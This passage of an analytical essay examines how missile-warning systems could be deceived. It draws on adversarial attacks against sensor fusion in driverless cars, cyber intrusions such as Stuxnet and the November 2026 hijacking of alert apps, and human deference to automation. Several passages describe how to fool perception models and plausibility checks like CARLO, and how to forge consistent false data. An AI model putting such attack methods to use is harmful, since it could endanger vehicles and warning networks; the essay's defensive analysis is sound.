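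Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of the software's steps. The software typically uses the camera to propose objects, then keeps only the radar readings that match a proposal. This usually removes a false radar echo on an empty road, but it may not remove a false object in the camera image, because some systems rely on the camera when no radar reading matches. Zhou and colleagues did not try to make both sensors detect the same false object, so their results do not answer Khan and Hasan's question.

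### Experiments with real objects

Physical tests are much rarer than simulations. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 15 include real-world tests and only 7 attack systems that merge sensors. Three of those seven falsify the data of a single sensor. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend adding another without testing whether it would have detected their attack.

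Cao and colleagues ran one of the few physical tests against both sensors. They designed and 3D-printed a traffic cone with a slightly misshapen surface that caused both the camera and LiDAR software to miss it. A LiDAR mounted on a real car failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, both sensors missed the object at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, hit the cone in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary cone.

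The ordinary cone makes this experiment far more informative than Khan and Hasan's. The experiment also shows that two sensors that rely on different physical effects can have a common cause of error, because an object's shape influences both. Cao and colleagues needed full knowledge of the software to design their objects, although the designs also worked about 75 per cent of the time against merged systems they had not been made for. They aimed to hide an object, which in missile warning would correspond to concealing an attack.

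Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used about 60 dollars' worth of mirrors to make a LiDAR report obstacles that weren't there. The LiDAR correctly times a pulse that bounces off a mirror, hits another object and returns the same way, but the software assumes the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports something 15 metres away, behind the mirror. On a test vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware, these false obstacles set off emergency braking. One possible defence they consider is a thermal camera, which detects heat instead of reflected laser light and is less likely to produce the same error.

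Other defences test whether the LiDAR data are physically plausible. One of them, CARLO, rejects an object if many laser pulses appear to have passed through it, as they could not with a solid car. Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO worked well at close range but did about as well as guessing against phantoms of 200 points at 30 metres. They could also make it reject real cars by placing false points behind them, so that pulses appeared to have passed through the cars. This worked in at least 40 per cent of attempts on a car 50 metres away.

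A false object must also behave plausibly over time. *ADoPT* (2023) describes a method that compares LiDAR points from one frame to the next and reports fewer errors than earlier defences. So far it deals only with false objects inserted in a single frame, although Hallyburton and colleagues had already made false points move smoothly over a sequence of frames.

### Differences between a car and a warning network

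None of these success rates applies to missile warning. Anyone can download much of the car software and the recordings, then rehearse an attack millions of times. An adversary would find this very hard to do with a warning centre's software. A driverless car also has to brake almost at once, without human review, whereas officers discuss a missile warning, if only for a few minutes.

Driverless cars and missile warning systems also arrange their sensors differently. A car's camera and LiDAR are close together and observe the same stretch of road at the same instant, so software can match a pixel to a laser point. Satellites and radars detect a missile minutes apart and in different places, so missile warning software would have to merge tracks or measured characteristics instead.

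The experiments are more useful as a guide to what engineers should test. Software that merges data from two sensors may depend almost entirely on one of them, or accept an accurate report from the second that is too vague to contradict the first. Operators of a warning system could look for both faults by altering one sensor's data at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, and checking whether the software's conclusion changes.

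### China's confirmation practice

China has both kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology needs. Alex Richter and Makena Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, judge that it probably has no firm requirement for the two to confirm an attack separately. Their article is about what China calls an early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch nuclear weapons in response to a warning, before the enemy's first warhead explodes. Under this policy, a false warning could lead directly to a nuclear launch.

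Some of the evidence on Chinese missile warning comes from technical papers. Researchers linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that would merge data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. In 2017 and 2018, other military researchers published AI-assisted methods that combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into a single output.

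The rest of the evidence concerns the priority China gives to speed. A government white paper in 2015 emphasised early warning and rapid response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defence University, treats rapid response and missiles on high alert as prerequisites and has very little about false alarms. More recently, a director at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom also cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, unlike American military analysts.

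Chinese experts discuss false alarms. One, writing in the military's newspaper in 2021, used the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden both affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. But a leader can have full control over a launch and still receive only one merged assessment of the warning.

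The safeguards that Richter and Tom found in Chinese research are mostly technical. One method combines several scans before it reports a target, and two studies examine what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. This work makes each sensor more reliable, but it does not require confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

Research on merging data is weak evidence that a country has no separate confirmation rule, and Richter and Tom caution that such research doesn't necessarily mean the rule is absent. The American military requires two kinds of sensor to report an attack, but it is also developing software to combine warning data. An analyst who had read only about the software might wrongly conclude that the United States had no such rule. Published papers describe what researchers have tried, which may differ from what a command centre uses, and China could easily keep its real procedure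 secret.

The evidence on speed is somewhat stronger but still indirect. Radar confirmation comes minutes after the first satellite report, and a military that removes security measures to save time may be reluctant to wait for it.

Richter and Tom say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that merged results are used only to advise or support the people making the assessment, not as the basis for a launch, or that software assesses each kind of sensor separately. They would also expect the leaders of a government with strong safeguards to show more interest in false alarms. They find few of these signs in Chinese military publications, but stress that the secrecy of the subject makes high confidence difficult.

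They are mainly concerned with ballistic missiles. They think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft to shoot them down, and that it does not plan to launch nuclear weapons based on such a warning. If they are right, it matters less that low-flying weapons are hard to confirm with a second sensor.

### How a fused verdict can hide a missing check

A fused verdict is a single conclusion drawn from several sensors. Warning software could produce one by multiplying the likelihood ratios from the satellites and the radars, which is correct if their errors are independent. Two very different situations can then produce the same verdict.

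| Situation | Infrared evidence | Radar evidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree | 10 to 1 for an attack | 10 to 1 for an attack | 100 to 1 for an attack |
| Sensors disagree | 1,000 to 1 for an attack | 10 to 1 against | 100 to 1 for an attack |

If an attack had seemed 50 per cent likely beforehand, the software would report 99 per cent confidence both times. An officer who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the radars had detected anything. Under dual phenomenology, the second warning would remain unconfirmed.

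The statistical argument for merging is that, if all the numbers are right, a warning of the second kind is as credible as one of the first, so a rule that rejects it discards good evidence. Richter and Tom add that merging reduces the effect of noise, saves time and lets the system keep working when one sensor fails.

Deception makes the numbers less trustworthy. Suppose an adversary cannot fake the radar echo, but there is one chance in 100 that it is faking the infrared signal. By the limit derived earlier, the infrared evidence can favour an attack by no more than 100 to 1. The combined evidence in the second situation, which was 100 to 1, falls below 10 to 1. Where the sensors agree, it falls only to about 92 to 1. Requiring each sensor to pass its own test reduces efficiency somewhat but protects against a serious mistake about one of them.

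The software could also make the sensors less independent without anyone noticing. Car software keeps radar readings that match an object the camera has already proposed, and warning software might likewise use a satellite detection to decide which faint radar tracks to keep. Suppose a stray track passes the ordinary radar test once in 1,000 times, but passes a relaxed test, used after a satellite detection, once in 50. A real missile is then at most 50 times as likely as a stray track to pass the relaxed test, compared with at most 1,000 times for the ordinary test, yet the display might show both confirmations the same way. The Cuban pilot's sighting in 1962 depended on the radar track in a similar way.

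Software can merge sensor data and still keep the separate check. It could assess each kind of sensor on its own, save both results, and show them beside the merged one. American operators already rate infrared and radar coverage separately. But Richter and Tom warn that people under severe time pressure may rely on a high-confidence merged result and skip the comparison.

### American software for warning data

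Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes two American projects. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi does not say whether operators would still receive each sensor's report separately.

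Such software could help because people may be unable to examine all the data in time. Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and identify faulty equipment, which has caused several false alarms. A simple program without AI could have caught the June 1980 failure immediately by checking whether the command posts' displays agreed. Learned software might do better with subtler faults, such as a sensor whose errors change gradually over several months.

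Deliberate fakes are harder to catch. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, but a staged launch or well-made false data could match those records.

Zhou and colleagues propose a check that looks for disagreement instead. For a car, it takes the distance to an object according to the camera, d₁, and according to the radar, d₂, and divides the difference by their combined uncertainty:

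e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂).

If the camera puts a car at 30 metres, give or take 2, and the radar puts it at 45 metres, give or take 1, then e is 5 and something is clearly wrong. To find out which sensor is at fault, the software could compare each reading with what it expected from the previous few moments. Zhou and colleagues have not tested the idea. It could expose a phantom created in one sensor's data, but a phantom that both sensors place at 30 metres would give an e of zero. The work on power grids shows how an attacker who knows a check can design false data to pass it.

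Software that filters out false tracks could also help an enemy hide real ones. CARLO discarded real cars after someone made them look physically impossible, and an attacker might similarly try to make real missiles look like errors. If the software marked doubtful tracks but left them on the screen, operators would have more to read but could still overrule the software.

Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context, which an AI system may lack. A better filter would not have helped in the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, because the radars made no error. A program that matched radar tracks with announced launches might have, if someone had entered Norway's notice of the launch.

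## Breaking into the network instead of fooling the sensors

Most of the deceivers described so far gave sensors something false to detect. An intruder can instead alter the sensors' reports on their way to the people who use them. Whether a corroboration rule catches the forgery depends mainly on where the intruder enters the network.

### One intruder, two confirmations

An intruder who controls only the line from one radar can forge a report of 30 missiles from that radar. But the satellites have detected no launches, so the rule leaves the warning unconfirmed, as it would if a fault in the radar had produced the report. The intruder could still hide a real attack or make officers distrust the radar.

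An intruder who controls a computer that receives both satellite and radar reports can add 30 false launches to the satellite reports and 30 matching tracks to the radar reports. The warning then meets the confirmation rule, even if both sensors are working correctly and detect no missiles.

Better protection for the shared computer helps only up to a point. For an intruder who tries the shared computer and then the two separate links,

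P(false confirmation) = s + (1 − s)pq.

Here s is the probability of getting into the shared computer, p is the probability of getting into one sensor's link, and q is the probability of then getting into the other's. Suppose that s is 1 in 100 and that p and q are each 1 in 10. The shared computer is ten times as hard to enter as either link, yet it accounts for half of the total risk of about 2 per cent. If both links use the same equipment, a weakness in one usually exists in the other. Suppose this raises q to 8 in 10. The risk then rises to about 9 per cent, and most of it comes from the links.

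Physically separate links therefore give little protection if they have the same weaknesses. For this reason, Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends building networks from dissimilar parts, although such parts are much harder to integrate.

Unal and Lewis (2018), researchers at the London policy institute Chatham House, applied the argument to American missile warning in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. They point out that dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, can fail if intruders have compromised the communications that carry the sensor reports. The American system also depends on centres for intelligence, weather, space control and missile warning. Unal and Lewis think that an intrusion into some of these would at least reduce confidence in the rule.

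### Recorded readings at an Iranian enrichment plant

Stuxnet is the best-known case of intruders showing operators false readings from real equipment. It was a malicious program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet. According to *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016), the program probably arrived on a USB drive that an employee plugged in without knowing what was on it. One version interfered with the valves that control gas flow into the centrifuges, and a later one changed how fast the centrifuges spun.

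Security researchers who analyzed the code found that it recorded readings during normal operation and played them back while it was damaging the machines. The recordings were consistent with one another because they came from the same plant at the same time. Unlike the power grid attackers, the people who wrote the code did not need to calculate a consistent set of false readings. Extra gauges would not have helped if their readings had passed through the same compromised controllers.

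Instruments outside the control system could have revealed the false readings on the control room's screens. These could have been a separate speed or vibration meter with its own display, or a pressure gauge read at the machine. A worker nearby might also have heard the change in speed. The broken centrifuges showed that something was wrong, but not what caused it. One of the planners told the journalist David Sanger that the planners expected the Iranians to blame poor parts, poor engineering or their own incompetence.

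Stuxnet replayed recordings of normal operation to hide real damage. The equivalent in missile warning would be to replay data from a quiet night during an attack. To fake an attack, an intruder would need different data, such as exercise data like that of 1979. Stuxnet's developers also had more time than a false missile warning would allow. They spent years preparing, and the damage could build up gradually while the Iranians looked for a fault.

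### False nuclear alerts in Ukraine and Russia, November 2026

In November 2026, intruders sent false nuclear warnings to the public in two countries at war with each other. They broke into phone apps that pass on alerts, not into the military systems that detect missiles.

The Ukrainian app, Air Alert, had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year. On Sunday 1 November, at about 10.48 pm in Kyiv, it began sending false alerts, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The alerts warned of radiation, a chemical hazard and street fighting in the capital. One announced the launch of an Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps to spread fake nuclear attack warnings*, reports that the alerts appeared genuine and used the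 app's familiar voice.

About three hours later, at around 2.45 on Monday morning in Moscow, the Russian emergencies ministry's app also began sending false warnings. These said that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region of Russia, and advised users to shelter in cellars with three weeks' food. The Insider lists ten regions where the text appeared. The ministry's channels on the messaging services Telegram and Max carried it too.

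Both sets of messages contained obvious mistakes or jokes. The Ukrainian alerts were in Russian, although official messages in Ukraine must be in Ukrainian, and one contained a link to a hacking group's Telegram channel. The Russian message was full of swearing and listed the warheads' delivery system as the P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones.

Ukraine's air force soon posted on Telegram that the enemy had probably compromised the app and that there was no radiation threat. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), a Reuters report, says an all-clear followed each false alert. The developers turned off notifications, suspended the service and began restoring it early on Monday. Air raid sirens, the national warning system and the city's app, Kyiv Digital, kept working. The Russian ministry confirmed that hackers had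 broken into its app, which it called a supplementary source of information. It said sirens, loudspeakers, text messages, television and radio were unaffected. It did not say how many people had received the false warning.

Two groups claimed responsibility. The link in the Ukrainian alert led to Hitcore Corp, which nobody seems to have heard of before. DC8044, which describes itself as an independent hacking community based in Kyiv, claimed the Russian attack and published what it said were the technical details. These claims are weak evidence, because anyone can make one. Antoniuk treats the second attack as retaliation for the first, which fits the timing, but Reuters could not verify who was responsible, and The Insider found no confirmation that the same people were behind both.

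The Ukrainian app's developers said on 4 November that the attackers had got in by breaking into a duty operator's workstation, according to 24 Kanal's *Air Alert developers comment at length on the hacking of the app* (2026). The false alerts therefore seem to have come from a computer authorized to send real ones.

The air force could contradict the app because it had its own information and its own way of reaching the public. InternetUA's *Russian hacker attack on Air Alert* (2026) quotes the air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, as saying that the military gives the app checked information about drones and cruise missiles but does not own the app. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for the app to be much use. The intruders got in near the end of the chain that carries information from the military to the public, and Ihnat said that the armed forces were still working normally.

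People who tried to check the alerts elsewhere may not have found independent evidence. The developers of eTryvoga, another Ukrainian alert service, also had to suspend automatic warnings for a time, perhaps because it used the same data. In Russia, the ministry asked people to trust only its website and official social media accounts. The nuclear warning had also appeared on the affected Telegram channels during the night.

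Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, thinks the hackers wanted to undermine trust in the warning system (Chyrenko, 2026, *Disinformation centre explains why hackers broke into the Air Alert app*). If so, it didn't matter much that the messages were crude. The authorities were expecting another large Russian strike within days, and people who had learned to doubt the app might have been slower to take shelter.

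Earlier attacks used other routes. In February 2023, Russian radio and television stations broadcast false air raid warnings. The emergencies ministry blamed a hacked server, but the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the attackers had imitated a satellite's signal. Later that year, a group called AnonGhost reportedly sent some users of an Israeli rocket-alert app a false warning of a nuclear bomb. All these attacks targeted public channels. They show that people are willing to send false nuclear warnings and can sometimes do so through official channels, but they are poor evidence that anyone could do the same inside a military network.

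### The evidence on nuclear systems

The best-known scenario comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Its report *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes a crisis with Russia in which screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The president knows that someone may have faked the warning but has no time to find out before deciding whether to launch. The report says this could "absolutely" happen, and suggests that someone might tamper with infrared sensors during manufacture or send false alerts through the warning computers.

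Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's main evidence is two false warnings, one caused by a faulty chip in 1980 and the other by sunlight that Soviet satellites registered as missile launches in 1983. These incidents show that a false warning can appear on official screens, but not that an outsider could get into the network, make the false data consistent and keep officers from finding the error. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that both were accidents, and that as of 2018 no one had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system.

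There is better evidence that intruders can enter closed military networks. Unal and Lewis describe a 1997 National Security Agency exercise which found that hackers could break into American military telecommunications through commercial software. Futter describes a real breach in 2008, when malware from an infected USB stick left in a car park compromised classified American networks. The malware, reportedly Russian, was designed to steal secrets. Most known attacks on nuclear-related systems have been espionage of this kind. Espionage is very different from faking an attack, but an intruder who wanted to fake one would also have to study the network first.

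Official reviews have been pessimistic too. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. Chatham House's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication*, a study of NATO's networks, cites a 2018 audit of American missile defence by the Pentagon's inspector general. The auditors found sites that lacked basic precautions. Some did not encrypt technical information in transit, some had no intrusion detection on classified networks, and some let people log in without a second proof of identity. Missile defence and missile warning are different systems, but they do a similar job.

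The reported case closest to an intrusion into a warning network dates from 2007, when Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Israel allegedly used a program called Suter to enter the Syrian air defence network, see what its radars were detecting and take control of them so that they would miss the aircraft. Futter says it remains unclear how the program worked, or whether someone had compromised the network in another way. If the story is true, the intruders hid a real attack rather than faking one.

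There is quite strong public evidence that attackers have broken into military networks, weaker evidence that they have manipulated what military sensors report, and no public evidence that anyone has inserted a complete false missile attack. Governments have obvious reasons to keep such incidents secret, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be in most fields.

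### A third party with something to gain

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a false warning would most likely come from a third party or a non-state group. A hostile state would have more reason to disrupt its enemy's warning system and hide a real attack. Futter similarly expects states to try to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and terrorists or other outsiders to try to start a crisis between two nuclear powers.

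The outsider would have to make one power believe that the other was attacking. If it controlled a shared point, it could make imaginary missiles appear to come from the other power's territory, which it could hardly do with real rockets. It would also want both powers to overlook the possibility of a third party. A political crisis would help, because each would already suspect the other.

Lindsay includes such a plot among 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation, but he suggests that it might not be rational, since few governments could expect to benefit from a nuclear war between two other countries. On this view, the governments most able to fake an attack also have the most to lose. Groups other than states may be more willing to provoke a war, but he thinks they are unlikely to have much ability to attack nuclear command networks.

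This is a good reason to think the plot unlikely, but it doesn't rule it out. A capable state might want only an alert or a diplomatic rupture, and misjudge how far the crisis would go. A smaller group might recruit someone who already had access to the network. The argument also depends on skills remaining scarce. In 2018, Unal and Lewis were already concerned about cooperation between hackers and organised criminals, which could give a group the expertise it lacked.

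The November hacks show how confusing even a crude version can be. Each country received a false nuclear warning within hours of the other. Two groups claimed responsibility, but outside reporters could not establish who had done it. No government appears to have mistaken either message for a real attack, but a leader with only minutes to respond could not wait for an investigation that takes weeks.

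### Why an intruder might fail

Isolation from the internet is the most obvious obstacle to an attacker. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that much of the nuclear command system was old and that some of it used dedicated point-to-point wires, which made it very difficult to attack from outside. Futter warns that modernisation could remove this protection by adding software and connections.

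Stuxnet and the breach of 2008 show that malicious software can cross such a gap. Unal and Lewis conclude that governments should stop relying on gaps and add further layers of security. But getting a program into an isolated network does not by itself let an intruder control it from outside. Lindsay explains that attackers on a sensitive target need to receive reports from their program and send it new instructions. A false attack would have to begin at a chosen moment and match the sensors then in service. An intruder who could not communicate with the program would have to build the timing and sensor details into it beforehand, or rely on someone inside.

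Secrecy makes that preparation harder. According to Chatham House, an attacker would have to map the network, work out how its parts depend on one another, find a way in, disable the backups, and then write and test the program. If the operators changed the configuration, the attacker would have to redo some of this work.

Rehearsal may be the hardest part of breaking into a warning network. To rehearse, an intruder would need a convincing copy of the network's computers and procedures, including the telephone calls that officers make when something looks wrong. Lindsay adds that commanders would want proof that an operation would work before they approved it. Without a rehearsal, they would be taking an enormous risk on a program that had never run against its target.

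The intruder would also have to stay hidden throughout. If the defenders had a 2 per cent chance of finding the intrusion each month, the intruder would have slightly less than an even chance of escaping notice for three years. Unal and Lewis point out that some intrusions remain undiscovered for years, so the monthly chance of detection could be much lower against a skilled attacker.

Discovery would itself be dangerous. According to Lindsay, a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, since both begin the same way. In a crisis, it might assume an attack was being prepared. Lindsay expects anyone who took this risk to want some insurance against failure, such as nuclear weapons of their own. Few third parties would have such insurance.

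These obstacles are greatest for someone trying to fake a complete and convincing attack. A much simpler program could interrupt reports or make officers doubt them. Chatham House notes that experts disagree about how serious the threat to nuclear command networks is, and secrecy makes the disagreement hard to settle from outside.

### Three defences and their gaps

Engineers can authenticate messages, send them by separate paths, and give commanders direct access to sensor readings. The table compares these defences with the two-sensor rule, on the assumption that the direct readings pass through the sensor's own computer before leaving each site.

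| Where the false data enter | Two-sensor rule | Authentication | Separate paths | Direct readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false echo at one radar | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The line from one sensor | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| The computer at one sensor | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| A centre that processes both sensors' reports | Misses | Catches only if the sensors' own codes reach commanders | Catches if one path avoids the centre | Catches |
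| The computers at both sensors | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Authentication tests where a message came from. In a common method, the sender's equipment calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, then sends the code with the message. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If someone has altered the message on the way, the codes will not match. This works very well against an intruder who controls the line but doesn't have the key.

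But authentication shows who sent a message, not whether someone had deceived the sender's sensor. A Soviet radar crew tracking the CIA's false aircraft in 1962 could have authenticated every report. Authentication also doesn't help if the intruder controls the sender's computer, as seems to have happened with the Ukrainian app. An old message keeps its valid code, so an intruder could replay it unless the receiver also checks a time or serial number. A code can't recover a report that an intruder has deleted.

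Where the equipment adds the code also matters, because the code can reveal only changes made to the data afterwards. In 1980, a code would have exposed the random twos only if the equipment had calculated it before the data reached the faulty chip. Similarly, if a processing centre checks the sensors' codes and then sends a fused verdict under its own code, commanders can be sure only that the centre sent the verdict. To detect tampering inside the centre, they would need the original reports with the original codes.

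The limit derived earlier for agreement between sensors gives a rough idea of what authentication can achieve. Suppose that an adversary can fake both sensors on one day in 10,000, and that 60 per cent of those successes come from altering messages on the lines. Perfect authentication would prevent that 60 per cent, reducing the rate to one day in 25,000. Agreement could then favour an attack by up to 25,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. This is an improvement, but still far from the million to one that two independent sensors seemed to offer.

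Separate paths let the receiver compare two copies of a report. An intruder on one path can alter only one copy, so the receiver will see that the two don't match. Unal and Lewis mention the use of both digital and analogue routes in nuclear command, which makes a single method of attack less likely to work on both. The copies will still match if the intruder altered the report before the paths divided. Paths that look separate on a diagram may also share a cable, software or maintenance staff.

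A mismatch also doesn't show which copy is false. With three paths, the receiver could accept the version that two of them agree on, though an intruder who controlled two paths could then get a false version accepted. With only two paths, officers might have to choose between a report of an attack and a report of no attack. An adversary who wanted to cause doubt would need to alter only one of the reports.

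Direct access to sensor readings protects against false results from a processing centre. It let officers quickly recognise that the apparent attack of 1979 was false. It does not help if a sensor is deceived or a computer at the sensor site is compromised.

Nobody can read a satellite's raw data in the time available, so in practice "raw" data means data that has passed through less software, preferably software that the main display doesn't use. Commanders also need people on duty who can interpret this data and have the authority to contradict the processed warning.

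## How people judge when someone sets out to deceive them

The best-known person to contradict a missile warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov correctly judged that the reports were false.

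### Five missiles

The Soviet designers had tried to prevent this kind of error. Forden explains that American satellites looked down on the whole surface of the Earth, while the Soviet ones watched its edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Light reflected from clouds also had to pass through much more air to reach a satellite at that angle. But that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that the satellite received as much reflected sunlight as possible. The system had been working only since the previous year, so this may have been the first such alignment since it began operating.

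Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that the United States would start a war with a massive strike. He said later that nobody would start one with only five missiles, which could do little damage. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he said in interviews that he had a feeling something was wrong. But Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad, which gave him less reason to doubt the warning.

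Petrov made his first judgment on evidence from one kind of sensor. Accounts of the incident often mention that Soviet radars did not confirm the attack, but at first it was too early for them to detect missiles from the United States even if an attack was under way. The lack of radar confirmation became strong evidence only later. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he felt relieved after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

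The accounts differ on what Petrov did and how sure he was. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. In the BBC interview, Petrov said he had telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Both may be true, if he reported the alarm but not an attack. He also said in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even, which is much less confident than his remark about five missiles suggests. Nearly all of this comes from Petrov himself, years afterwards, and people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember having better reasons for it than they had at the time.

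Petrov's false alarm was an accident. Suppose that 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that 90% of faults like this one would show that few. A count that low then favours a fault over an attack by 90 to 1. But a deceiver who knew how Petrov reasoned would show hundreds of missiles, as a real attack probably would, and the count would not help distinguish deception from attack. Forden thinks that the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false ones.

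A deceiver could have planned around Petrov's other reasons too, by waiting until the satellites had a good record and timing the false launches so that leaders had to decide before any radar report was due. Only an intruder at the satellites' ground station could easily fake hundreds of launches. An attacker who knew that officers dismissed small numbers could also begin a real attack with five missiles.

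### The historical record of deception

Barton Whaley, a professor at Tufts University, made the best-known attempt to measure how well deception works in war. He analysed surprise in 168 battles from 17 wars between 1914 and 1968, and concluded that deceivers nearly always succeed, even against victims who are skilled at deception themselves. The CIA's journal summarised his paper to introduce a talk on warning by Davis and Grabo of the US National Indications Center, and called his statistics on the value of surprise impressive.

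People seem much easier to deceive when the false story fits something they already believe. It did in 110 of 131 historical deceptions (84 per cent), and surprise was more likely in those cases. Judging whether a story fitted is partly circular, though, because a historian who knows that a commander was deceived can usually find some earlier belief that the deception matched.

Selection is a bigger problem, because successful deceptions make good stories and failed ones often leave no record. Hardly anyone noticed Taxable's phantom fleet at the time, and few people would have heard of it if it had not been part of the Normandy landings. Suppose that armies attempt 200 deceptions and half succeed, but historians find 90 of the successes and only 20 of the failures. Their records would show a success rate of 82 per cent instead of the real 50.

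A later study, *Military Deception in Focus*, found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations in a random sample of 40 historical battles. Earlier estimates had been above 80 per cent, which suggests that the way cases were selected had inflated them. The sample is small, and the study measured how often commanders use deception, not how often it works. But if the older collections contained too many deceptions, they probably contained too many successful ones as well.

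Whaley's cases also differ from a faked missile attack. A surprise attack succeeds because the victim fails to recognise a real attack, or expects it at the wrong time or place, whereas a faked attack succeeds only if the victim believes in an attack that isn't happening. The cases are therefore better evidence that people miss real attacks than that they accept false ones.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

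In 1973 Egypt used repetition to make Israel discount Egyptian preparations for war. Egyptian troops repeatedly held exercises along the Suez Canal, and the army called up reservists and sent them home roughly 20 times that year. In the spring Israel mobilised some of its forces in response to signs of an attack, at considerable cost, but no attack came. When Egypt began another large exercise on 1 October, Israeli military intelligence had good reason to expect it to end like the others.

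A simple rule of probability shows why this was reasonable and also why it was dangerous. If an event has not happened in n trials, and nothing else is known about its likelihood, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will happen next time at

1/(n + 2).

After 20 Egyptian call-ups without an attack, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5 per cent, that the next one will lead to war. But the rule assumes that every call-up has the same chance of leading to war. Egypt's leaders decided which one would, so the earlier call-ups gave no indication of whether the last would end in an attack.

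Israeli intelligence also held a theory, later known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This made contrary evidence easy to explain away. At the start of October a young intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Soviet advisers' families then left Egypt in a hurry, but on 5 October the head of military intelligence still rated war unlikely. Early the next morning a well-placed Egyptian source persuaded Israel's leaders that an attack was coming that day. The source said it would come at sunset, but Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, while Israel was still mobilising.

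Officers who had seen 20 warnings come to nothing would be more inclined to dismiss the next. Repeated false alarms could therefore help an adversary hide a missile attack, but they would be a poor way to prepare a fake one. An adversary who wanted to rehearse with small deceptions over several years would face the same problem, because each rehearsal that officers notice makes them harder to convince.

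The Israeli analysts expected peace and failed to foresee the war. Officers who expect an attack, as they might in a crisis, could make the opposite mistake and believe that a fake attack is real.

### Deference to advice from a machine

Officers on a warning shift often see a computer's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on such conclusions "automation bias". The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable, is "algorithm aversion".

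People can die when crews trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the crews usually left the automatic settings on. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

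Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds when given advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

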